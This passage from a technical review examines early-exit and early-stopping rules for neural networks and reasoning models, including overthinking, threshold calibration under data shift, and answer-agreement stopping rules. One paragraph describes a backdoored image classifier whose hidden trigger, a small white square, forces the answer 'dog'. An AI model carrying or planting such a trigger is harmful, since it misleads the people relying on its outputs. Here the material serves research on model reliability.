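In *Unsupervised Early Exit in DNNs with Multiple Exits*, Narayan, Hanawal and Bhardwaj (2022) applied strong dominance to neural networks and used it to build an algorithm that learns which exit to use. They state the equality $G=D$ without limiting the number of classes, though the result they rely on is for two classes. Their experiments classify reviews as either positive or negative, so this error does not affect them.

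In their language model with eight exits, about 40% of film reviews and more than half of Yelp reviews violated strong dominance at some exit. These figures overstate the problem for comparisons with the final output. The last exit was wrong on only 17% of the film reviews, so on at least 23% the prediction must have changed from right to wrong and back again. These reviews cannot be gained queries, because the final output is correct. That leaves up to 17% of film reviews, which is still large compared with a disagreement target of a few percent.

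Narayan and colleagues warn that strong dominance may fail when the data change, and they suggest first checking it on labelled data from the new domain. An operator who assumes strong dominance to avoid labelling would therefore need labels to check it.

### Overthinking

Computation that continues after a model has reached a correct answer is usually called overthinking. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) distinguishes a wasteful form, in which the answer stays correct, from a destructive form, in which the answer becomes wrong, violating strong dominance.

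In one study, researchers attached six early classifiers to VGG-16, an image-recognition network, without changing its predictions. On a task with 200 classes, the network's final output was correct for 59% of images. For another 16%, the final output was wrong but at least one early classifier was correct. One of these images showed a banana, which the first classifier labelled correctly and the last layer labelled as ice cream. The first classifier had responded to the banana's overall shape, while the last layer had responded to details at its exposed tip.

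Even a network that improves with depth on average can classify an image correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that this happened to about 30% of test images in a network whose accuracy rose at every exit (*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*).

A system with a confidence threshold would get only part of these gains, because it has to stop at the right point. In Kaya and colleagues' networks, correct predictions that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. Most of the overturned predictions would fall below the threshold, so the system would continue to the wrong answer.

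Kaya and colleagues also describe a case where agreement with the final output is a harmful target. Their network had a backdoor that made it answer "dog" whenever an image had a small white square in one corner. On images with the square, the final output was right 12% of the time. The square had most of its effect in the last layers, so early exit with a confidence threshold of 0.8 was right 84% of the time. Early exit and the final output must therefore have disagreed on at least 72% of these images. If an operator recalibrated the threshold to 5% disagreement, accuracy on these images could be at most 17%.

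Reasoning models also abandon right answers. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning at every line break and asked for an answer each time. In one example, a model was asked what would happen to a food web if the gulls disappeared. It correctly answered that krill would decrease, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase. The language model Qwen3 reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one for 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

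Some of these right answers must be lucky guesses. Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, which gives many chances to hit the right one of four options. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main explanation, because on questions about images, the problem was more common with free-form answers (24%) than with multiple choice (11%), and random guessing would produce the opposite pattern. Either way, the counts measure what a perfect stopping rule could gain, but applying such a rule requires the correct answers.

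Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often later answers were wrong once an interim answer had been right. The rate ranged from 0.83% for gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics to 20.59% for R1-Qwen3-8B on a hallucination benchmark. A model that samples its answers will sometimes switch between right and wrong by chance, so they also generated eight answers at each randomly chosen stopping point and compared the drops in accuracy along each chain with what chance alone would produce. On average, accuracy fell 1.2 percentage points more than expected between an earlier and a later point, and 3.6 points more in the worst case they highlight. This suggests that models do reason their way out of right answers, but less often than the raw counts imply.

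Early exit can therefore improve accuracy slightly. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports a gain of one percentage point for models without a thinking mode, and attributes it partly to stopping before the model overwrites a correct answer. A limit on disagreement with the final output still caps the losses from early exit, but it also counts these gains as errors, which can make the system run longer and lose them.

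### Two worlds with the same data

Even when strong dominance holds, it gives only the difference in accuracy between exits. The accuracy of the final output remains unknown, and more unlabelled data will not reveal it.

A hypothetical assistant answers yes-or-no questions about a shop's returns policy. In world A, the policy is the one the model learned, and its final outputs are right on 90% of questions. In world B, the shop changed the rules last night, and the same outputs are right on 60%. Customers haven't heard about the change, so they ask the same questions in both worlds. The model gives the same interim answers, confidence levels and final outputs, so the logs are identical.

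Any method that uses only the logs must give the same estimate of accuracy in both worlds. An estimate of 75% is 15 points off in each, and any other number is further off in one of them. A longer log would not help, because it would also be the same in both.

Strong dominance can hold in both worlds. Suppose the served answer and the final output differ on 4% of questions, and the final output is right on all of those. They agree on the other 96%, and are both right on 86% of all questions in world A and 56% in world B. The final output's accuracy is therefore 90% in world A and 60% in world B. Early exit lowers accuracy by four percentage points in each world, which equals the disagreement rate, but we can't tell from the logs which world we are in.

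Hanawal and colleagues formalize this by splitting the problem into two distributions. The first is the distribution of the outputs, which an observer can learn to any precision. The second is the distribution of the correct answer given those outputs, which the observer can't learn however many outputs they see. A method can learn the best stopping point across a set of possible worlds only if the outputs alone determine a best choice in each.

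Even when a shift is visible in the inputs, an operator without new labels must assume something that connects the new inputs to the old ones to estimate accuracy. Suppose customers start asking about a new product. The operator can see that the questions have changed, but the correct answers depend on the rules for the new product. The labelled questions from before the launch are equally consistent with different sets of rules, so they can't show which answers are correct.

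Covariate shift and label shift are two assumptions of this sort. Under covariate shift, the operator can reweight labelled reference queries to match the new traffic, provided the reference queries include every kind of question in that traffic. Under label shift, the operator needs only the new mix of classes. Unlabelled data can't confirm such an assumption, because it concerns the correct answers, but they can sometimes contradict it, for example if new inputs resemble none of the known classes.

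### Fidelity or correctness

Researchers disagree about what a stopping rule should achieve. Schuster and colleagues aim for fidelity, meaning that the system reproduces the full model's answers with less computation. The argument for fidelity is that someone has already judged the full model good enough to use, and the threshold controls only how closely the system follows it. In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge that both their disagreement rate and their performance gap are "quite agnostic" to the network's accuracy. If fidelity is the goal, the monitor in the 90%-to-60% example worked correctly when it raised no alarm.

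The case for correctness is that a wrong answer can hurt users even if the full model would have made the same mistake. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues therefore count every confident stop on a wrong answer as an error. By this standard, no threshold could meet a 5% error target after the shift, so the operator would see the failure and know to use a better model or pass the queries to people. However, measuring correctness requires knowing the correct answers for queries in the new traffic.

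The lost-correct rate is a compromise between agreement and correctness. Dong and colleagues chose it because it isolates the effect of stopping, since a question that full reasoning gets wrong cannot be lost. They likewise trained their classifier to predict whether stopping would lose the question, rather than whether the interim answer was right. These two targets differ when the interim answer and the final output are both wrong. A classifier trained on correctness would discourage stopping there, and the system would use more tokens on a question it would get wrong anyway. But the lost-correct rate still requires labels, and it leaves out the final output's own errors.

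Fidelity seems the better target for setting the threshold. It needs no labels, it limits the harm from stopping early, and a threshold can do little about the final output's mistakes. Its main weakness is overthinking, which makes fidelity stricter than necessary and, in a case like the backdoor, harmful.

Deciding whether the system should still answer these queries at all is a separate problem. It requires some correct answers to check the output against, though perhaps not many. Suppose the operator labels 30 random queries from current traffic and raises an alarm if the final output is right on 22 or fewer. If accuracy is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is below 1%. If accuracy has fallen to 60%, the check will detect the fall about 96% of the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% as reliably would take several hundred labels.

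## Experiments that move a threshold to new data

A guarantee from a reference set no longer applies when the traffic changes, but an operator can't tell from this how many answers will be wrong. To find out, researchers have set a threshold on one dataset, applied it unchanged to another, and counted the errors.

### Forty-four moves between benchmarks

Dong and colleagues ran this test with four open reasoning models and five benchmarks. Besides GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, they used AQuA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They did not run every model on every benchmark, so they had 44 ordered pairs across the four models, each with one benchmark for calibrating the threshold and a different one for applying it.

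Dong and colleagues moved two kinds of stopping rule to new data. A fixed token budget cuts every chain of reasoning at the same length, and the model has to answer at that point. The learned rule is the classifier described earlier, which can stop the model at up to 14 points. It uses eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in its interim answer, whether that answer repeats the previous one, and how often words such as "wait" occur in the chain. For each rule, they used Learn-then-Test to find settings with a lost-correct rate of at most 5% on half of the calibration benchmark, then chose the setting that used the least compute. They repeated this over 50 random splits.

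On held-out questions from the same benchmark, the average lost-correct rate never exceeded 3.4% for the budget or 3.6% for the learned rule. On a different benchmark, each method's rate exceeded 5% in 18 of the 44 pairs, though not in exactly the same pairs. The worst rates were 50.8% for the budget and 45.0% for the learned rule, both when R1-Qwen-7B used its GSM8K settings on MATH-500. With full reasoning, this model solves 88% of MATH-500, so the budget lost more than half of the model's correct answers.

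The next table gives the lost-correct rates for Qwen3-8B in percent, first for the budget and then for the learned rule. The benchmarks go from shortest to longest average chain of reasoning, and rates above the target are in bold.

| Calibrated on (average chain) | Used on GSM8K | AQuA | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,459 tokens) | 3.2 / 3.6 | **7.9 / 17.8** | **13.0 / 15.2** | **22.6 / 21.6** | **26.3 / 27.4** |
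| AQuA (2,564) | 0.4 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 2.8 / 3.4 | **5.5 / 9.3** | **9.3 / 6.6** |
| MMLU-Pro (3,062) | 0.5 / 1.5 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 3.1 / 3.1 | **6.0 / 8.2** | **9.8 / 5.3** |
| MATH-500 (4,309) | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 2.5 / 2.9 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (6,809) | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 0.2 / 1.8 | 0.6 / **5.8** | 1.8 / 1.1 |

### From short chains to long ones

Almost all the failures are in the upper right of the table, where a rule set on short chains is applied to longer ones. Across the four models, 22 of the 44 moves were from shorter to longer chains. The budget exceeded the target in 17 of these, and the learned rule exceeded it in 16. In the 22 moves from longer to shorter chains, the budget exceeded the target once and the learned rule did so twice.

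A token budget that is ample for MMLU-Pro is too small for many GPQA-Diamond questions because the two Qwen3 models need longer to solve them. Of the MMLU-Pro questions the models get right, nine in ten have reached a lasting correct answer within about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, this takes about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. Similarly, when a budget set on GSM8K was applied to MATH-500, Qwen3-8B reasoned for about 1,250 tokens per question instead of more than 4,300.

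On the same move, the learned rule removed even more tokens than the budget did (74.1% against 70.9%) and lost about as many questions, even though it handles each question separately. One likely reason is that token count is among its features, and a count reached late in a GSM8K chain is reached early in a MATH-500 chain.

The form of the answers also seems to matter. GSM8K and AQuA both consist of word problems, but AQuA's answers are option letters, and on the move between them the learned rule lost 17.8% of questions while the budget lost 7.9%. Both rules exceed the target in eight pairs in the table. The learned rule loses fewer questions than the budget in the three pairs that keep the same answer format, and more in the five that change between free-form and multiple choice. A repeated or confident letter probably means something different from a repeated or confident number. The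 pattern is weaker for Qwen3-32B, where two of the five such pairs break it.

Average chain length only roughly predicts which moves are dangerous. R1-Llama-8B writes longer chains on MMLU-Pro than on MATH-500, yet both of its rules from MMLU-Pro exceeded the target on MATH-500, with rates of 5.8% and 7.1%. This model gets about 40% of MMLU-Pro wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions can't lose a correct answer, so they may partly explain why a threshold looked safe on MMLU-Pro.

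Moving from a benchmark with long chains to one with short chains wastes computation instead. In those 22 pairs, the transferred budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, while a budget calibrated on the benchmark in use would have saved 24.3%. The learned rule saved 14.8% instead of 28.0%. The operator still gets good answers but pays for unnecessary tokens, and can't tell from the logs that most of the possible saving is missing.

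### Setting the threshold again

Dong and colleagues then repeated the calibration on half of the new benchmark, using its correct answers. The average lost-correct rate fell below 5% in all 44 pairs. The budget's saving also recovered to 20.7%, the same as if they had calibrated it on that benchmark from the start.

Resetting only the learned rule's threshold and keeping the old classifier saved 23.1% of tokens with the Qwen3 models, slightly more than the recalibrated budget. Retraining the classifier on the new benchmark raised the saving to 28.2%. With the two R1 models, the old classifier saved 8.2% and a retrained one saved 14.3%, both less than the budget's 19.4%.

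So an outdated classifier reduced savings but not safety once it had a new threshold. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues trained the classifier only on other benchmarks and calibrated its threshold on the benchmark in use. In 7 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the saving was within three percentage points of what a classifier trained on that benchmark achieved, which suggests that a score can carry over reasonably well even when its threshold does not. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the saving was 44.0% instead of 45.7%. The worst case was Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, where the saving fell from 19.2% to 4.6%.

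Recalibration needs a minimum amount of data. If the true lost-correct rate is exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no losses among $n$ questions is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=59$. With fewer questions, no threshold can pass the test at 95% confidence, even with no losses, so the system has to reason in full every time. More data allow a less cautious threshold. Averaged over the 37 pairs with enough questions to compare, the recalibrated budget saved 13.9% with 100 labelled questions, 19.1% with 200, and 23.8% with half the benchmark.

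These experiments all used correct answers, but audits alone would have exposed the same failures, because the disagreement rate is never below the lost-correct rate. An operator could also recalibrate to a 5% limit on disagreement without labels, though the threshold would be more cautious. Dong and colleagues' transfer results don't show how much of the saving would remain.

### What counts as the final output

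A reasoning model produces a chain of reasoning and then a response to the user, so there are two ways to define its final output. Dong and colleagues mostly interrupt the model at the end of its reasoning and ask for a short answer, exactly as they do at earlier points. This isolates the effect of cutting the reasoning. The other option is to take the answer from the model's normal response.

The choice changes the Qwen3 models' accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. It makes a larger difference for the R1 models on GSM8K, where they end their reasoning after fewer than 200 tokens on average and work out the solution in the response. A short answer at the end of the reasoning is right on 83.2% of questions for R1-Qwen-7B and 66.0% for R1-Llama-8B, compared with 89.2% and 79.0% for their responses.

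When the response is the reference, more questions count as correct, so stopping early can lose more of them, but it also saves the response's tokens. For R1-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, the learned rule's saving rises from 8.2% to 19.6% and the budget rule's falls from 16.5% to 9.4%, which reverses their ranking.

This matters for the headline numbers, because Dong and colleagues did not repeat the 44 moves with the second definition. The rates of 50.8% and 45.0% come from R1-Qwen-7B with settings from GSM8K, where the reasoning is so short that the definition matters most. The highest rates for a Qwen3 model, 29.8% and 28.8%, are a safer guide to how bad an unchanged threshold can be. The learned rule's 18 failures include two moves with R1-Llama-8B in which the rule from GSM8K never stops early, so it loses nothing on any benchmark. Without those two moves, the learned rule failed in 16 of the 20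 moves from shorter chains to longer ones.

Anyone who recalibrates by agreement must also choose whether to measure agreement with the full response or with a short answer taken just before it. If users see the full response, the short answer may be the wrong one to use.

### Two more encouraging reports

Some earlier work found that calibration transfers better to new data. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the system mentioned earlier, whose classifiers read the model's internal activations. They developed it on s1K, a collection of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions, using 500 for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. On the test questions, three models kept their full accuracy with up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens. When the researchers applied the classifiers for one of these models, which has 32 billion parameters, to AIME 2024,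 GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, the reduction in tokens was at most 20%.

Excess caution could explain the drop, as when Dong and colleagues moved thresholds from long chains to short ones. But a fixed token limit did no better on the new benchmarks, so those benchmarks may contain less reasoning that a model can skip. Both percentages are also the best points on a curve of many thresholds, so they are a poor measure of what happens to any single threshold.

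The more useful comparison for recalibration without labels is between a version of the classifier that predicted whether the current answer was correct and one that predicted whether it matched the answer after full reasoning. The agreement version was trained without correct answers, but on the new benchmarks it generally stayed within its error limit, while the correctness version was overconfident and exceeded its limit. The agreement version also gave the better trade-off between tokens and accuracy.

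Wu and colleagues introduced the agreement version partly because a limit on wrong answers can be impossible to meet. It also lets the system stop reasoning about a question the model can't solve once the model has settled on a wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the system cut the most from long chains and from questions that the model got wrong even with full reasoning. The error they control is the gap between the classifier's predicted probability and the truth. This differs slightly from the disagreement rate, because a matching answer with a predicted probability of 0.9 still counts as an error of 0.1.

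In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) describe a system that can stop a model's reasoning whenever the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". A small classifier estimates whether an answer at that point would be correct. They trained and calibrated the classifier once per model, on the MATH collection of competition problems, and then used it unchanged on five benchmarks. They conclude that it generalizes well, even to CommonsenseQA, which involves no mathematics.

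The operator chooses a confidence setting, where a higher value means fewer early exits. Here are the results for the largest model, QwQ-32B, at two settings, again in order of average length:

| Benchmark | Tokens with full reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Change at setting 0.95 | Change at setting 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1,021 | 84.6% | +0.3 points | +0.3 points |
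| GSM8K | 1,406 | 95.2% | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 3,945 | 91.0% | −0.2 | −4.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 6,538 | 90.0% | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9,590 | 70.0% | −6.7 | −20.0 |

MATH-500 is a subset of the collection that supplied the calibration problems, so it hardly tests a move to new data. The threshold works about as well on the two benchmarks with shorter chains as it does on MATH-500, but less well on the two with longer chains, the mathematics competitions AMC and AIME. Dong and colleagues found the same asymmetry, which explains most of the apparent conflict between the two papers. AMC has only 40 questions and AIME 30, so the losses at 0.95 are three questions on AMC and two on AIME. At 0.80 they are five and six, which is harder to attribute to chance.

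CommonsenseQA is also an easy test of transfer. At the lowest setting, QwQ-32B used 61.4% fewer reasoning tokens on it, and its accuracy changed by 0.2 points. When shortening the reasoning affects accuracy so little, almost any stopping rule will appear to transfer.

The results for a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, look even better, with accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 68.0% to 76.2% at a setting of 0.95. But Akgül and colleagues capped the reasoning at 13,000 tokens, and on AIME this model's full runs averaged 13,427 tokens including the answer, so nearly all of them must have hit the cap. Early exit gains correct answers on some questions where full reasoning would run out of tokens first. Akgül and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so these gains can hide questions that early exit gets wrong and full reasoning gets right. On AIME, the small model solves 7 of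 30 problems both with full reasoning and at most settings, but these totals don't show whether early exit lost any of the problems that full reasoning solved.

Their recommended settings also depend on the test results. For each benchmark, they highlight the setting that saves the most tokens while accuracy stays within two percentage points of full reasoning. An operator with unlabeled new traffic couldn't choose a setting this way. For QwQ-32B on AMC and AIME, none of the five settings they tried meets the two-point limit.

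The paper's stated guarantee also doesn't match its results. Its formulas set a cutoff that lets through a chosen share of the points where stopping is safe, so a higher confidence setting should produce more early exits, but the reported results show fewer. The results better fit the paper's worked example, where the system stops only after ruling out the label "unsafe" at the chosen confidence. Even under that reading, a 5% error rate at each stopping point doesn't limit errors to 5% of questions. If a chain passes 20 points where stopping would be a mistake, and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering an exit, the chance of stopping too soon is 64%. Neighbouring points in a real chain are far from independent, so the true figure should be lower, but it will tend to grow with the length of the chain, which may partly explain why the long competition problems suffered most.

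### Image networks

Researchers found similar trouble in image networks before anyone applied early exit to reasoning models. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) tested networks with six early exits on small photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other damage. They compared practical exit rules with an ideal rule that uses the true label to stop at the first correct exit. With one network, the ideal rule was right on 80.3% of damaged CIFAR-10 images using 39% of the computation, while an ordinary network without exits was right on 70.4%. Practical rules improved on the last layer by only about one percentage point.

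The gap between practical and ideal rules was on average 5% wider than on clean images. The early exits had become overconfident, so the networks more often stopped before the first exit that would have given the right answer. Mehra and colleagues tried confidence thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 and found that raising the threshold did not close the gap. With a higher threshold, the networks stopped too soon less often but more often continued past a correct answer to a wrong one. No threshold would have restored the accuracy here, although a new threshold can restore a limit on disagreement. Training the networks on artificially altered images helped more than changing the threshold.

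Because that study varied the threshold throughout, it doesn't measure the damage from keeping a threshold unchanged. The test on DomainNet images in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* doesn't measure it either, because it compares accuracy at equal amounts of computation, but the test does show what happens to the scores that a threshold relies on. Besides the clip art mentioned earlier, the network trained on photographs received infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches.

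A common way to make confidence scores more honest is temperature scaling, which uses a reference set to fit one number per exit that makes all its confidences sharper or flatter. The usual measure of success is the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. According to the paper's text, temperature scaling reduced this error on the unfamiliar kinds of image. Its own table contradicts this:

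| Images | Calibration error before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Clip art | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Infographics | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Paintings | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Quick drawings | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Sketches | 0.04 | 0.23 |

Scaling nearly removed the calibration error on photographs but increased it on all five other kinds of image. The network was probably underconfident on photographs before scaling, and its low confidence happened to suit clip art and sketches, where it was right far less often. Scaling raised its confidence to fit the photographs, which left it overconfident on the other kinds. If the average gap of 0.18 between confidence and accuracy on clip art held at high confidence, the network would be right on only about 72% of the clip art images it was 90% confident about. A threshold of 0.9 that suited photographs would then let through far too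 many errors on clip art.

The paper's alternative to temperature scaling predicts whether stopping is safe, meaning that the current exit's answer is correct or that no later exit's would be. The authors call it robust to shift because it beat temperature scaling in 10 of 15 comparisons on the new kinds of image. The margins were small compared with the accuracy lost under the shift. With half the computation, accuracy on clip art was 30.3% with their method and 29.4% with temperature scaling, while both reached about 77% on photographs.

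### A shift that the exits create

Early exit can change the data that later exits receive even when the traffic stays the same. The first exit removes the high-confidence queries, so the second exit receives only the rest, which are harder on average.

Suppose a network with two early exits receives 700 easy images and 300 hard ones. The second exit would be right on 98% of the easy images and 80% of the hard ones, so its error rate on all 1,000 would be 7.4%. In use, the first exit answers 600 of the easy images and 50 of the hard ones. The second exit receives the other 100 easy images and 250 hard ones, and its error rate on them is 14.9%. If the operator lowers the first threshold so that the first exit also answers the remaining easy images, the error rate at the second exit rises to 20%, even though the second exit itself has not changed.

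The calibration rules described earlier avoid this as long as they count errors in the answers that the whole system would return. The risk comes from calibrating each exit separately, as temperature scaling on DomainNet did. LYNX has a similar problem because its calibration data include every "hmm" and "wait" in complete chains, but in use the system never reaches the ones after its stopping point. In one example, the model used 1,105 tokens to decide that a robe takes three bolts of fibre, and most of the chain rechecked an answer it already had. LYNX stopped at the second possible stopping point, after 258 tokens. The later ones, nearly all of them safe places to stop, would still count in a calibration set. So even on new problems from the MATH collection, the points LYNX reaches in use differ from those in its calibration set.

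Thresholds at different exits can't be recalibrated independently. Changing an early threshold changes which queries reach the later exits, so an operator has to measure the later thresholds again on those queries.

### From a jump to a drift

Real traffic seldom turns from school arithmetic into competition mathematics overnight. Dong and colleagues say themselves that their moves are larger than most changes in production. For one kind of gradual change, though, their results give a direct answer. Suppose a service calibrated on GSM8K slowly receives more questions like those in MATH-500, and let $w$ be their share of the traffic. With a fixed token budget, the outcome for each question doesn't depend on the others, so the lost-correct rate for Qwen3-8B is a weighted average of two numbers from the first table:

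$$R(w)=(1-w)\times 3.2\%+w\times 22.6\%.$$

It passes 5% when $w$ reaches about 9%. If the new questions resemble GPQA-Diamond instead, it does so when $w$ reaches 8%, and if they resemble AQuA, 38%. A service could therefore miss its target while more than 90% of its questions were still of the old kind. In the opposite direction, from MATH-500 to GSM8K, no mixture would miss the target.

These experiments do not cover drift that takes the traffic outside a mixture of two known benchmarks, such as every question becoming slightly harder or users writing longer prompts. Each move to a new benchmark also changes the subject, difficulty and answer format together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the damage. The switch is sudden and known to the experimenter, whereas an operator has to notice drift before deciding to recalibrate. Dong and colleagues did not test any method for detecting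 drift.

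## Experiments on stopping when interim answers agree

Without correct answers or final outputs, an operator can't tell how much worse a threshold works than when it was set. Self-consensus, which stops the model once successive interim answers match, seems to avoid this problem. If matching interim answers reliably predicted the final output, the operator could use them instead of labels or audits.

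### The case for stopping on agreement

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, cut chains of reasoning after every sentence, asked the model for an answer each time, and looked for the point after which the answer never changed. On mathematics, this point typically came after about 60% of the steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, measured how many interim answers on MATH-500 matched the model's own final answer at each point in the chain. Halfway through, 71% matched, so stopping every chain there would give a disagreement rate of 29%.

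The reasoning after an answer settles often has little effect on the final answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answer had usually settled by the sentence that most increased its confidence. On AIME 2025 problems, when they changed 20% of the numbers in the reasoning after this sentence, the model still gave its original answer 95% of the time. When they instead cut the reasoning off at this sentence and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model gave its original answer 61% of the time.

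*Settle* (2026) reports that 87.6% of Qwen3-4B's chains on MATH-500 reached a correct answer early and kept it, half of them within the first fifth of the chain. Stopping those chains at exactly that point would have shortened the average chain from 4,809 tokens to 2,065 and raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4%.

But all these studies locate the stopping point in hindsight. A live system sees only the answers so far, and an answer that has held for ten sentences may change in the eleventh. Liu and Wang also tested a rule that a live system could use, which stops when ten consecutive sentences give the same answer. These are its results for R1-Qwen-32B, including on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning:

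| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with the agreement rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

The rule did well on factual questions and lost little accuracy on school arithmetic, but it failed on everything harder. If answers on mathematics settle after about 60% of the steps, stopping as soon as they settle would save roughly 40% of the reasoning. The rule saved 75% on MATH-500, so it must have stopped many chains before their answers had settled.

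### A test of 3,520 rules

Ten matching sentences may have been a poor setting, so Mo and colleagues searched a wide range of settings. They ran R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 with three random seeds each, giving 18 combinations of model, benchmark and seed. They saved every chain and asked for interim answers on copies of it, so every rule was tested on the same reasoning and none could alter it. They subtracted the tokens used for interim answers from each rule's savings.

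Each rule stops if enough of the last $W$ interim answers match. Mo and colleagues tried eight values of $W$ from 1 to 30 and required 60%, 80% or 100% of the answers to match. They combined these settings with different intervals between interim answers, different minimum lengths before stopping, and filters for hedged or malformed answers, which made 3,520 rules in all.

They preregistered the test, meaning that they fixed the rules and the pass marks in advance, though in their own repository and not with an outside registry. A rule could pass at any of three gates:

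| Gate | Largest accuracy loss | Smallest token saving | Share of the 18 combinations where it must save tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

Mo and colleagues split the problems into training (60%), development (20%) and test (20%) sets, and applied the gates to the development set. No rule passed any gate. Only 40 rules kept the accuracy loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. Rules that saved 10% of the tokens lowered accuracy by at least 2.7 points, those that saved 20% by at least 6.2, and those that saved 30% by at least 11.8. Even without counting the tokens used to ask for interim answers, the best rule within the one-point limit saved only 2.1%, so those tokens were not the main problem.

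They also ran CertaIndex, a published stopping rule, on the same chains. By default, it stops once three answers match and contain no hedging words. It used 77–90% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 56–70 points. Its creators had tested this version on an easier benchmark, where answers settle sooner.

### Answers given before the model has one

Mo and colleagues asked R1-Qwen-7B for an answer every 64 tokens on MATH-500 and noted the first time three answers in a row matched without hedging. This happened in 1,477 of 1,500 chains. The matching answer was correct 50.5% of the time, whereas the same chains were correct 90.7% of the time when run to completion.

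One problem gives the sine of an angle and asks for a related cosine. The first 27 interim answers, covering nearly half the chain, were all 0. The model then reached the correct answer, −24/25. Another problem asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. For more than two thirds of the chain, the interim answer was "D", although the question has no multiple-choice options. The prompt requires an answer, so the model writes something even when it has not worked anything out.

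If these early answers are placeholders, they should depend on how the question is worded, whereas a model that had settled on an answer, even a wrong one, should give it under either wording. Mo and colleagues tested this by asking for answers at the same points in the same chains with two wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording was noticeably more accurate overall.

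Two annotators also sorted 134 cases in which the matching answers were wrong. The model had settled on a wrong answer in 24.6% of them and had not yet settled on any answer in 56.7%. The other 18.7% were formatting errors, such as the letter D. These cases come from a single run on MATH-500 with a short token limit, so the proportions could differ elsewhere.

### Why repeated answers are not independent votes

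Agreement is good evidence when it comes from separate attempts. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time. If it works through the question three times independently and gives the same answer each time, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}\approx 92.7\%.$$

Successive interim answers come from the same chain, so a mistake made before the first answer can affect all of them. In the extreme case, every later answer repeats the first, and if the first is right 70% of the time, three or ten matching answers are also right 70% of the time.

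Real interim answers fall somewhere between these extremes, since a model sometimes corrects its mistakes. This is a plausible explanation of Mo and colleagues' results, but they did not vary the degree of dependence to test it directly.

### Waiting for longer agreement

A natural remedy is to wait for more matching answers. The next table shows the effect across all 3,420 saved chains, with an interim answer every 128 tokens and all $W$ answers required to match. The third column counts stops on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. The last column gives the disagreement rate, calculated from that count, over every chain that finished within its token limit, including those the rule never stopped. The rate is a range because the number of finished chains is somewhere between 3,167 and 3,420.

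| Matching answers required | Tokens saved | Stops on an answer later abandoned | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 60.3% | 56–60% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 33.7% | 30–32% |
| 5 | 59.7% | 20.5% | 17–19% |
| 8 | 43.6% | 13.7% | 10–11% |
| 12 | 32.0% | 10.6% | 6.3–6.8% |
| 16 | 23.5% | 9.0% | 4.1–4.5% |
| 24 | 12.9% | 7.0% | 1.8–2.0% |
| 30 | 8.2% | 7.2% | 1.3–1.4% |

Requiring more matching answers before stopping lowers the share of bad stops at first, but that share levels off near 7%. When the rule requires more than 24 matching answers, the disagreement rate falls only because the rule hardly ever stops.

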